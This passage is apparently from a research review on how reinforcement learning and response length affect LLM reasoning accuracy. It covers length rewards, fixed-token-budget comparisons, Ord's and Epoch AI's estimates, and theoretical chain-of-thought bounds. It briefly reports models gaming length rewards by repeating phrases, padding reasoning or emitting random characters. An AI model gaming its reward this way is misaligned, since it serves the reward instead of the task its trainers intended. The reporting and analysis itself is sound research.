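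With enough training, the model also exploited the reward by repeating itself to lengthen its answers to hard questions, and it used the word "alternatively" less often. When Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated phrases, responses got shorter and test scores improved.

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* combines the same two ingredients in a method called length-incentivized exploration (LIE), which aims to encourage in-context exploration. The target length *T* for each problem is the length of the starting model's response plus a fixed increment. The reward is *c* plus two further terms. The first is

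$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} -\eta\,(T - n) & \text{if the answer is wrong and } n < T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with η set to 0.3/9,000, so a wrong answer 3,000 tokens short of its target loses 0.1. The second term subtracts a fixed amount from a response that repeats a ten-token sequence more than ten times. (As printed, the formula would apply only if every sequence in the response did so, which can hardly be the intention.)

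Although the length penalty is small, it has a large effect on problems the model cannot solve. Suppose all four responses to a problem are wrong, the target is 2,000 tokens, and the responses have 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Ordinary GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. With the length term, the rewards range from −0.05 to 0, and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. This division cancels η, so whatever its value, the method trains the model only to write more on such a problem.

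In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and tested with a limit of 32,000. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of other questions.

| Training method | Mathematics | Mathematics with LIE | Other questions | Other questions with LIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6% | 46.9% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| GRPO, higher limit on increases | 49.9% | 52.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
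| GSPO | 49.4% | 53.8% | 66.1% | 67.6% |

The paper's summary gives average gains of 4.4% on mathematics and 2.7% on other questions, but the two figures come from different training methods. GSPO gained 4.4 points on mathematics and 1.5 on other questions, while the 2.7-point gain on other questions came with plain GRPO. Allowing larger increases in a token's probability, one of DLER's remedies, added 6.3 points to GRPO on mathematics without any reward for length, nearly twice what LIE added to GRPO.

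Still, mathematics scores rose with all three methods and in every model tested. With GSPO, the gains were larger for smaller models, at 7.6 points for 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 points for 8 billion. These were base models that give fairly short answers. If longer answers themselves raise accuracy, rewarding length should help such models most.

### Separating length from repetition

An ablation tested LIE's length term and repetition penalty separately and together. The results appear only as training curves, with no table of scores. With the length term alone, accuracy rose above that of plain GSPO, but responses became extremely long and a much smaller share of their text was new. With the repetition penalty alone, the text stayed varied but short. Accuracy was highest and most stable with both terms.

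The size of the increment also mattered. Asking for 100 or 500 extra tokens worked well, but asking for 8,000 at once made the model repeat itself and lowered its accuracy. A model can apparently learn to use extra length when it is added gradually, but it pads its reasoning when it has nothing useful to add.

Some of the added text looked like search. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, count signs of backtracking, and the count rose from 103 with GSPO to 121 with LIE. In 40 responses to AIME problems, the average width of the reasoning's branching also rose, from 2.15 to 2.30. These changes are small, and they do not show that the extra branches produced the extra right answers.

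### Why more distinct states need not mean more right answers

The theoretical argument for LIE treats each run of ten tokens as a "state" the model has visited. A response of *n* tokens contains at most about *n* distinct states, so the paper argues that responses must be longer to raise the limit on exploration.

By definition, a response can't contain more distinct states than tokens, but this limit matters only when the response is close to it. A 4,000-token response with 2,500 distinct states could add up to 1,500 more without getting longer. More states also don't necessarily lead to more correct answers. Random characters can reach the limit without solving anything, and a reworded sentence counts as new even if it repeats an earlier idea.

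In one of the paper's own experiments, rewarding the model directly for distinct states sharply increased their number, but the model had begun to write random characters and stray LaTeX symbols, and its accuracy fell. The paper also reports a correlation above 0.96 between length and the number of distinct states during training, but this adds little evidence because it nearly follows from the definition.

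The other half of the argument is that long responses are exponentially unlikely. If the chance of stopping is at least ε at every token, the chance of a response of *n* tokens is below (1 − ε)^(*n*−1). But ε can be very small, because a model hardly ever stops in the middle of a sentence. If ε is one in a million, the formula allows a probability of up to 99% for a response of 10,000 tokens, so the case for LIE rests on its test scores.

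### Training without the right answers

In their main experiments, Xin and colleagues left correctness out of the reward altogether. A response earned one point for putting a valid mathematical expression in the answer box, whether or not it was right. It could also earn a length score, which depends on *x*, the response's length as a share of the maximum:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - 2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 - 2(2x - 1)^2 & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

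The score rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. Training allowed responses of up to 3,072 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023.

| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
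| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.9% |

Training on format and length reached 92% to 107% of the score from training on correctness. These percentages overstate the benefit of training on format and length, because the 72-billion-parameter model had 87% of the correctness-trained score before any training. As a share of the gain from training on correctness, the range is 78% to 123%, which is still surprisingly high for a reward that never uses a right answer.

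Most of the gain came from rewarding format, which alone produced 15.0 of the 20.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Liu, Chen and colleagues found this model, among others, very sensitive to the prompt template, so it probably learned in large part to cope with Qwen's template. With 64 tries per problem, the model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 before this training and 94.4% after being trained on format and length.

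The effect of the length score is the difference between the two middle columns. It ranges from 0.1 to 5.3 points and is the study's best evidence that a reward for length can help. With the 7B model, however, accuracy was only 51.0% when the researchers replaced the smooth curve with straight lines that peak at the same length, slightly worse than with format alone. Five runs with smooth curves all scored between 55.0% and 57.4%. The researchers conclude that the exact shape matters little, but this gap could mean that it matters a good deal, or that the scores are noisier than they appear, since each model answered each problem only once.

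The reward also did not simply favour longer text. The 7B model's responses shrank for the first 30 steps, then grew by 14% on average as accuracy improved. When the researchers moved the reward's peak to the maximum length, responses quickly approached the limit and the cap began cutting them off. When they moved it to a tenth of the maximum, responses kept shrinking and accuracy eventually fell. Ordinary training on correctness shortened the responses and still raised accuracy by 16.4 points.

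### Letting the rollouts choose the direction

A length reward can favor longer responses on some problems and shorter ones on others. He et al. developed CARE, which samples 16 responses to a problem and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight and the longer eight. If the longer eight are more accurate, each response gets a bonus of *n*/*L*. If the shorter eight are more accurate, each response loses that amount, and if the two groups tie, length doesn't affect the reward.

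CARE uses the training data to determine whether to favor longer or shorter reasoning on each problem. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems by 2.6 points in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and by 1.0 point in the 8-billion-parameter model, while using 8% to 11% fewer tokens.

The training cap of 6,144 tokens probably influenced that choice. Before training, the smallest model already averaged 5,246 tokens on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training set, so many of its longest responses must have hit the cap. This makes shorter responses look better than they are. The choice was also noisy. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight of the 16 responses, picked at random, the result changed in about a quarter of the cases where the full group had shown a preference.

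### Forcing a finished model to continue

Researchers can also lengthen reasoning without any training. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, they blocked the token that ends a model's thinking and inserted "Wait" instead, repeating this as often as they liked. They used three models distilled from R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave these results:

| | Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
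|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, normal | 385 | 82.2% |
| GSM8K, extended | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| GSM8K, extended much further | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| MATH-500, normal | 2,657 | 83.2% |
| MATH-500, extended much further | 16,109 | 78.3% |

Moderately extending the model's thinking also helped on MATH-500, raising accuracy by 1.5 points at about 5,000 tokens. The researchers call the early gains an illusion because the model's answers also became more scattered. That seems too strong, since the model did get five more answers in a hundred right, whatever the cause. On GSM8K, using 16,000 tokens for separate responses and taking a majority vote worked far better than extended thinking, raising accuracy by 10.1% over normal thinking.

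These results are better evidence about the existing models than about training, because nothing had taught the models to use the extra text. Reinforcement learning changes what a model writes after "Wait" by reinforcing the continuations that lead to right answers. In *e3*, by contrast, one long response increasingly beat two shorter ones as training on Countdown went on.

Forced extension also applies to every response, including correct ones. On GSM8K, the model starts with 82% of its answers right, so reconsidering can make far more answers wrong than it can correct. LIE's length term avoids this by applying only to wrong answers.

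*Re²* found that for most wrong responses, continuing from just the first 20% gave the model a significantly lower chance of success than starting again. Continuing a failing approach for longer is therefore unlikely to help much. Extra tokens are more useful if the model abandons its first approach, but a reward for length alone doesn't teach it to do that.

### Changing the content instead of the length

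When added length helped, it mostly came in small increments, on problems the model had got wrong, and with a penalty for repetition. Even in those cases, training changed the content of the reasoning as well as its length. No experiment here raised length while holding content constant. The closest case is the accidental padding in runs that rewarded length without restraint, and Yeo and colleagues got better scores by removing that padding.

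Kim and Yang (2026) came closer to the reverse experiment in *TRACE*. They trained the distilled 1.5B model on GSM8K with rewards for correctness and for the number of sentences. In a second run, they added a reward for well-structured argument. A small classifier labelled each sentence's role, and sequences such as evidence followed by a claim earned a higher reward than repeated expressions of doubt.

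| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| correctness and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| correctness, length and structure | 84.69% | 59.90% |

On GSM8K, the reward for structure added 6.8 points, more than twice the 3.1 points gained from rewarding correctness and length together. Kim and Yang gave both runs the same length reward to keep their responses comparable in length, although that doesn't guarantee similar lengths. They did not train a model on correctness alone, so it is unclear whether the length reward contributed to the 3.1-point gain.

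## How much of the gain remains at a fixed token budget?

A benchmark score under a token limit depends on both how often a model finishes and how often its finished answers are right. The large gain that Bounhar and colleagues reported on olympiad problems, for example, probably came mostly from finishing more often. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) identifies mismatched budgets as one source of distortion in reported gains, and repeats published comparisons with the budgets matched.

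### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang compared twenty published reinforcement-learning models with the thinking bases they started from, always under the same token limit. If *f* is the share of responses that finish within the limit, and *r* is the share of finished responses that are right, then

$$\text{pass@}1 = f \times r$$

Suppose a base model finishes 50% of its responses within the token budget and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 0.40. After reinforcement learning, it finishes 80% of its responses and still gets 80% of those right, for a score of 0.64. The score has risen by more than half, entirely because the model finishes more responses.

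When both shares change, the gain splits into a finishing part *F* and a reliability part *P*:

$$F = (f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})\, r_{\text{RL}}, \qquad P = f_{\text{base}}\,(r_{\text{RL}} - r_{\text{base}})$$

If finishing goes from 50% to 80% and reliability from 60% to 70%, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.56. The formulas assign 0.21 of the 0.26 gain to finishing and 0.05 to reliability. The finishing figure includes 0.03 that exists only because both shares rose. Assigning that 0.03 to reliability instead would make the figures 0.18 and 0.08. Yang checked that the main results do not depend on this choice.

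The third part, reach, is meant to capture problems that the trained model can solve and its base cannot. Yang calls a problem unsolved if a model finishes all eight responses and gets every one wrong. Reach is the trained model's score on the problems its base left unsolved, minus the base's score on the problems the trained model left unsolved, with both scores averaged over the whole test. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The trained model is right half the time on two problems its base left unsolved, and the base is right half the time on one problem the trained model left unsolved. Reach is then (1 − 0.5)/100, or half a percentage point. Yang takes reach out before computing the other two parts, so the three add up to the whole change.

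The twenty models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and include DeepScaleR and the model from *e3*. Each answered 300 physics problems and MATH-500, and Yang added a harder physics set and a set of recent competition mathematics as checks. Physics makes up at most about 1% of the training data for nearly every model, so it tests whether the gains carry over to another subject. Physics also leaves more room for improvement than MATH-500. Among the responses they finished with 16,000 tokens, the smaller base models got 85% to 91% right on MATH-500 but only 21% to 56% right on physics.

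### Under a tight limit, mostly finishing

With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the base models finished between 12% and 65% of their physics responses and between 56% and 90% of their MATH-500 responses. At these limits, changes in how often models finished accounted for 82% of the change in score (71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500). These shares count losses as well as gains, because some models had learned to write longer responses and so finished less often than their base models. For ten of the models, Yang registered a prediction, before generating any outputs, that finishing would account for most of the change. The prediction held for all ten, but this is a weak test because every base model often ran out of tokens.

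A base model that fails to finish might also be unable to solve the problem even with more tokens. To test this, Yang picked the problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher than the base model, then gave the base model 64,000 tokens.

| Limit at which Yang picked the problems | Trained model at that limit | Base at that limit | Base with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
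| 4,000 tokens | 68% | 44% | 80% |
| 8,000 tokens | 65% | 38% | 59% |

Yang picked the problems with half of the responses and scored the models on the other half, so lucky responses did not inflate the gap. On the problems picked at 4,000 tokens, the base model scored higher than the trained model when it had up to sixteen times as many tokens. The table does not include the trained model's score at 64,000 tokens, so this result is not evidence that the two are equally good. It does suggest that the base model was mainly short of tokens at 4,000. Anyone limited to 4,000 tokens would still be better off with the trained model.

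Yang's own training run shows the same thing in a single model. The run trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen thinking model on physics problems with a cap of 12,000 tokens. On 87 hard held-out problems, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.26. The share of responses that finished rose from 39% to 69%, while the share of finished responses that were correct stayed at 38%. The model also used words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often per response, so it seems to have saved tokens by hesitating less.

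In further runs, Yang tried to teach the model what it was missing by supplying the physical setup of each problem, for instance as a hint in the prompt or through a stronger derivation. None of the methods that could be evaluated clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but its success rate on 293 other hard problems did not change. The runs lasted at most about sixty updates, and most methods were run only once, so they are weak evidence about training at the scale of the published models.

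### With enough room, mostly reliability

For the question of length, it is more useful to compare the models when each has as many tokens as it had in training. In four of the twenty cases, the base model still often ran out of tokens. In the other sixteen, it finished at least 93% of its physics responses, so there was little to gain from finishing more of them.

| Physics, at each model's training cap | Finishing | Reliability |
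|---|---|---|
| four models whose base often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| sixteen models whose base nearly always finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Reliability rose in all sixteen models. The near-zero figure for the other four is partly an artefact, because the problems a model newly finishes tend to be hard and lower its success rate on finished responses. When Yang counted only problems that both models finished, the four gained 2.1 points in reliability. The gain stayed positive in all of the other sixteen and was clearly above zero in twelve of them.

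Grading accounts for some of this gain. In 12 of 40 sampled cases where a trained model was right more often than its base, the difference came from the form of the answer or how the checker marked it. But regrading with a language model lowered the reliability gain by only about 8%. The twenty models also provide fewer than twenty independent tests, because they share seven bases and eight of them start from the distilled 1.5B model.

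The gains were larger and more varied on competition mathematics, which is closer to what the models trained on. The last column again counts only problems that both models finished.

| Model and test limit | Share finished, before and after | Finishing | Reliability | Reliability, both finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 8,000 | 20% → 89% | +22.7 | −5.5 | +0.6 |
| *e3*, 16,000 | 43% → 62% | +9.9 | −4.9 | +1.5 |
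| DeepScaleR, 24,000 | 74% → 97% | +7.0 | +1.1 | +4.3 |
| AceReason 7B, 32,000 | 91% → 100% | +5.0 | +6.1 | +7.4 |
| QuestA, 24,000 | 93% → 63% | −17.1 | +18.9 | +8.7 |

The *e3* row counts somewhat against the view that this training taught the model to search, because nearly all of the gain at its own cap came from finishing. But Setlur and colleagues tested the model with up to 32,000 tokens, and a test at 16,000 cannot rule out a larger improvement at 32,000.

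Response length can also change under a fixed token limit. After training, QuestA finished far fewer responses within the limit because it had learned to write more, and the extra text may partly explain why its finished answers improved. AceReason finished more of its responses than its base did and still became more reliable, so reliability can evidently improve without more responses exceeding the limit. Yang found no significant link across the models between the change in the length of finished responses and the gain in reliability, but with so few models, the analysis could have missed a moderate link.

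To see what had improved, Yang had a language model compare right and wrong derivations of the same physics problem and identify the step that decided the outcome. In all 26 cases with a decisive step, that step also appeared somewhere in the base model's responses. In 17 of them, the base model's wrong responses stated the step but failed to carry it through. The trained models seem to have become better at carrying through steps that the base model could already state. However, no human checked these particular judgments, and stating a step is much easier than recognizing that the solution depends on it.

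### What eight samples can show about reach

Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points for every model on all four sets. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a model is to fail eight times by chance.

| Chance of solving the problem on one try | Chance of 8 failures | Chance of 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | almost 0 |

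Eight failures therefore make it unlikely that the base solves a problem a third of the time, but they can't show that the problem is beyond it. Many problems that seem to show a new ability will be ones the base happened to miss. For this reason, Reach subtracts the reverse cases, where the base succeeds on a problem the trained model failed eight times. With 16,000 tokens on physics, there were 153 of these, while the trained models succeeded 128 times on problems their bases had failed eight times.

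Yang then drew more samples. On four of the bases, the trained models had 121 such wins with eight samples, but the base solved 87 of those problems when given 56 more tries. Of the remaining 34, 22 no longer counted as wins when both models answered again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. The physics really differed in the other 3. Another 23 wins at other limits included 2 such cases, for a total of 5 in 144.

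The definition can also miss new ability, because it requires the base to finish all eight responses. If the base never gets a problem right but leaves even one response unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in models whose base had enough tokens, and about a third in models whose base did not. Even with 64,000 tokens, the bases in the first group solved only 6 of the 72 such problems that the trained models had got right. Counting all such problems as unsolved would still leave reach below 2 points for that group, but would raise it to 6.7 points for ProRL v2.

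A small average gain can also hide real gains on a few problems. On the harder physics set, QuestA and KnowRL, two models trained with partial solutions or hints, together had 19 solid wins on problems their base models had failed eight times. Thirteen of those wins held up when a language model checked the answers.

### Ord's estimate from models without reasoning training

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimates that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making longer reasoning productive, and that comparatively little remains at a fixed number of tokens. This sounds like the opposite of Yang's conclusion.

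Ord plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that can think for more or less time. The scores rose roughly in a straight line, much as reward did in the Magistral analysis, and Ord drew a line through them. Ord then added the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, the older model from which Sonnet 3.7 probably came. The vertical gap between Sonnet 3.5 and the line shows how much better the reasoning model would do with the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer responses.

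| Test | Gain at the older model's length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 82% in the first row has nothing to do with Yang's 82%; the two figures measure different things and agree by chance.

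The data came from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI split the improvement about evenly between reasoning training and longer thinking. It credited training with everything Sonnet 3.7 gained with extended thinking off, although the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a benefit of length, which is the right choice for a comparison at fixed length. The two splits also use different units, because Epoch AI converted scores into the extra pretraining that would have produced them.

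Ord's split depends on one pair of models, and Anthropic has not confirmed that one came from the other. As Ord points out, if the true starting point was better than Sonnet 3.5, training would account for even less of the gain. A bigger problem is that nobody measured the older model with thirty times as many tokens. It might have gained very little from them, in which case the same 34 points on MATH would depend on training and length together, like the part of Yang's split that could be attributed to either. Ord effectively accepts this by claiming that training made the long responses worth writing.

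The estimate is relevant to whether a finished model needs long responses in use. Sonnet 3.7 scored much lower when it thought for less time, but it had not been specially trained to answer briefly. DLER's models kept their average accuracy with much shorter responses, so the line in Ord's plot may not be the best a model can do at each length.

### Ten thousand times the training for a hundred times the thinking

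Later the same month, Ord asked in *How Well Does RL Scale?* what further reinforcement learning would add. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows accuracy on AIME rising with the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the computing power used for each answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both appear to cover about a hundredfold increase.

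On the second chart, 100 times more computing per answer (inference) raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. On the first, 100 times more reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much per tenfold increase. At 15 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases, so it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to get the same gain as 100 times more inference.

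The ratio depends heavily on how the chart is read. A literal reading gives 33 points over a hundredfold increase, or 16.5 per tenfold, which makes the ratio about 4,000. OpenAI's curve for o3, its next major reasoning model, gives some support to the larger ratio, because accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in training. The charts also don't show response length at each stage of training. If responses grew longer, as R1-Zero's did, the training curve already includes some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

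Ord's comparison of successive models comes closer to testing a fixed token budget. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar on two other tests. So even on Ord's account, later reasoning models do better at the same length, although differences other than reinforcement learning may have helped.

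### Epoch AI's reply and later data

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning improves performance largely through longer outputs, and that using more tokens is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with them. But it adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any number of tokens.

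Its main objection to the 10,000-fold figure is that the figure comes from a few points on unlabelled charts, and that the slope depends on the training method. In one study it cites, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. With twice the slope, the 60-point gain would take two tenfold increases in training instead of four, and the figure would fall from 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. That study used far less compute than OpenAI did, so it shows that the estimate is fragile but doesn't provide a better one.

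Epoch AI also argues that long reasoning does not stay expensive. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* (2025) found in a large set of benchmark prices. The token counts are more relevant here, since cheaper hardware lowers prices without changing how much a model has to write. The length needed for a given score is therefore not fixed, though newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides their reinforcement learning.

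Longer responses can also mean that a model is attempting bigger tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates this from using more compute on the same task. A model that writes ten times as much on a job that would take a person ten times as long has not become less efficient. Ord replied that plots of the task length OpenAI's models can complete against cost show the curves for successive models crossing, so the newer model is not always better for the money. Greenblatt answered that those curves came from stopping a model partway through a run with a larger budget. A model that leaves an essential step until late will look bad on such a plot, even if it could have finished sooner if it had known the limit. Yang's results at tight limits have the same weakness.

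The UK AI Security Institute published more systematic data in June 2026 in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models with budgets of millions of tokens. Increasing the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the models' average FrontierMath score by about 12 points, but a far larger increase added almost nothing on a set of medical questions. Newer models generally gained more from the large budgets, so a test at one modest limit understates how much they have improved.

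McFadyen and colleagues also split the improvement between generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. They define reach differently from Yang, counting a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, regardless of how an earlier model did. By that measure, newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on five of the six they solved those tasks more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four benchmarks, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath, which supplied only 12 problems, or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Successive generations also differ in their pretraining, so these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They do suggest that the small reach in Yang's comparison is specific to one stage of training, and that whole generations of models progress differently.

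### Two different starting points

Ord and Yang can both be right because they measure different stretches of the same path. A made-up model shows how.

| Stage | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning training | 500 | 30% |
| After imitating long traces | 10,000 | 60% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 65% |
| The finished model, held to 500 tokens | 500 | 35% |

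Ord's method compares the first stage with the finished model. Of the 35 points gained, 5 remain at 500 tokens and 30 (86%) depend on length. Yang's method starts at the second stage, where the model already writes 10,000 tokens, so the remaining 5 points appear as better reliability, and none requires a longer response.

Ord and Yang also hold different things fixed. Ord compares models at the small number of tokens the older one wrote. Yang sets a limit that the models may or may not use up. Under a low limit, a thinking base does badly because it writes too much, so reinforcement learning can raise its score by making it write less.

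Yang's one comparison with a short-answer base model shows the opposite. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning alone, and its responses got longer. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the base model finished 98% of its responses and the trained model finished 65%. No public record shows how much of Sonnet 3.7's added length came from reinforcement learning and how much came from imitating long traces beforehand, so we can't tell from Ord's figures which of the two made long reasoning productive.

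## How many reasoning steps a problem requires in theory

For some families of problems, computer scientists can prove that a model needs a long chain of thought no matter how it is trained. The proofs rely on a limit of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only the output of the layer below. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer problem adds work within each layer but no sequential steps. A model with 40 layers does 40 rounds of computation before it writes its next token, whether the problem has ten words or ten thousand.

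A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. It reads each token back as input, so the result of one set of 40 rounds becomes the starting point for the next. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call the longest computation a model can do without such readable intermediate steps its opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its number of layers, so it can teach the model to use its depth better or to write more steps, but it cannot add depth.

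### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, ABCDE, and a problem lists *n* rearrangements to apply in turn. The first swaps the first two objects, and the second moves the last object to the front. In the simplest trace, the model writes out the row after each rearrangement, starting with BACDE and then EBACD. Each step depends only on the previous row and the next rearrangement, so the model can compute it in a single pass through its layers, and the whole trace takes *n* steps. The model can't just count how often each rearrangement occurs, because order matters. Applying the same two in the opposite order gives AEBCD.

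Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem by writing out *n* steps, but cannot solve it without written steps once the list is long enough. The proof that it cannot assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed but unproven conjecture that, roughly, circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can.

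Slowly growing depth would be enough here, because a model can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of applying them one by one.

| | *n* = 10 | *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps, one per rearrangement | 10 | 10,000 |
| Trace length at ten tokens per step | 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Rounds needed when combining in pairs | 4 | 14 |

The trace for the longer list would exceed even the 65,536-token cap at the end of R1-Zero's training, while the shorter list may need no trace. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the problem with 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements and measured how long a list each model could combine in one pass. Models with two, four and eight layers managed about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements. That is far more than one per layer, so they must have combined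 several at a time. Ten rearrangements are therefore easy for a four-layer model, but 10,000 are far beyond an eight-layer one. A model with dozens of layers might have room for the fourteen rounds of pairing that 10,000 rearrangements require, but training would still have to find that solution.

When the trace gave every running result, the models solved problems of every length tested, up to 128. When the trace skipped some results, accuracy stayed at chance. A four-layer model that can combine 30 rearrangements in one pass should be able to combine a few per step, so this failure probably comes from the training rather than the architecture.

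The steps also have to contain the right text. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, models answered correctly 71% to 80% of the time on lists of 32. When He and colleagues replaced the finished trace with filler, accuracy fell below 2%, about the same as guessing among 60 answers. Filler gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but no intermediate results to build on.

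### From no written steps to polynomially many

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it writes. The table combines these results with those of Li and colleagues.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | at most what fixed-depth circuits can compute, even with gates that take a majority vote (the class TC⁰) |
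| about log *n* | little or nothing more |
| about *n* | anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, including composing permutations of five objects |
| polynomially many (*n*², *n*³ and so on) | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

A simple argument explains the second row. If *n* is 1,024, log *n* is 10, and ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 traces. A shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it, so ten sequential steps give no more power than a wider circuit would. With 1,024 steps, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible traces, far too many to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

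These results concern idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision grows slowly with text length. To show what written steps make possible, they also assume that each attention head (the part that looks up earlier tokens) averages equally over the tokens it selects, and they slightly change how the model normalises its internal values. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, which makes the class in the last row somewhat larger than P. Both papers show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

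*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget of at least *n* steps, where *n* is the input length, a budget that grows slightly faster makes strictly more problems solvable. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about *n*^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of *n*. Earlier results could separate only budgets as far apart as *n* and *n*⁹. Le and colleagues closed most of that gap by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input. The proof shows that such problems exist but does not give a natural example.

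### Minimum trace lengths for particular problems

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for specific tasks without relying on any conjecture. The proofs assume a transformer in which each attention head attends to only one token. For such a transformer, deciding whether a string of *n* bits has an odd or even number of ones takes a number of written steps proportional to *n*. The same holds for finding the median of *n* numbers, computing the middle digit of a product of two *n*-digit binary numbers, and composing permutations of five objects.

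The proof shows that when a trace is much shorter than the input, one can fix some of the input bits so that the attention heads use only those. The remaining bits then cannot affect the model's answer. But flipping any one of them changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the model must be wrong on some inputs. By contrast, the model needs no trace to check whether all *n* bits are ones, because a single zero makes the answer no and one head can find it.

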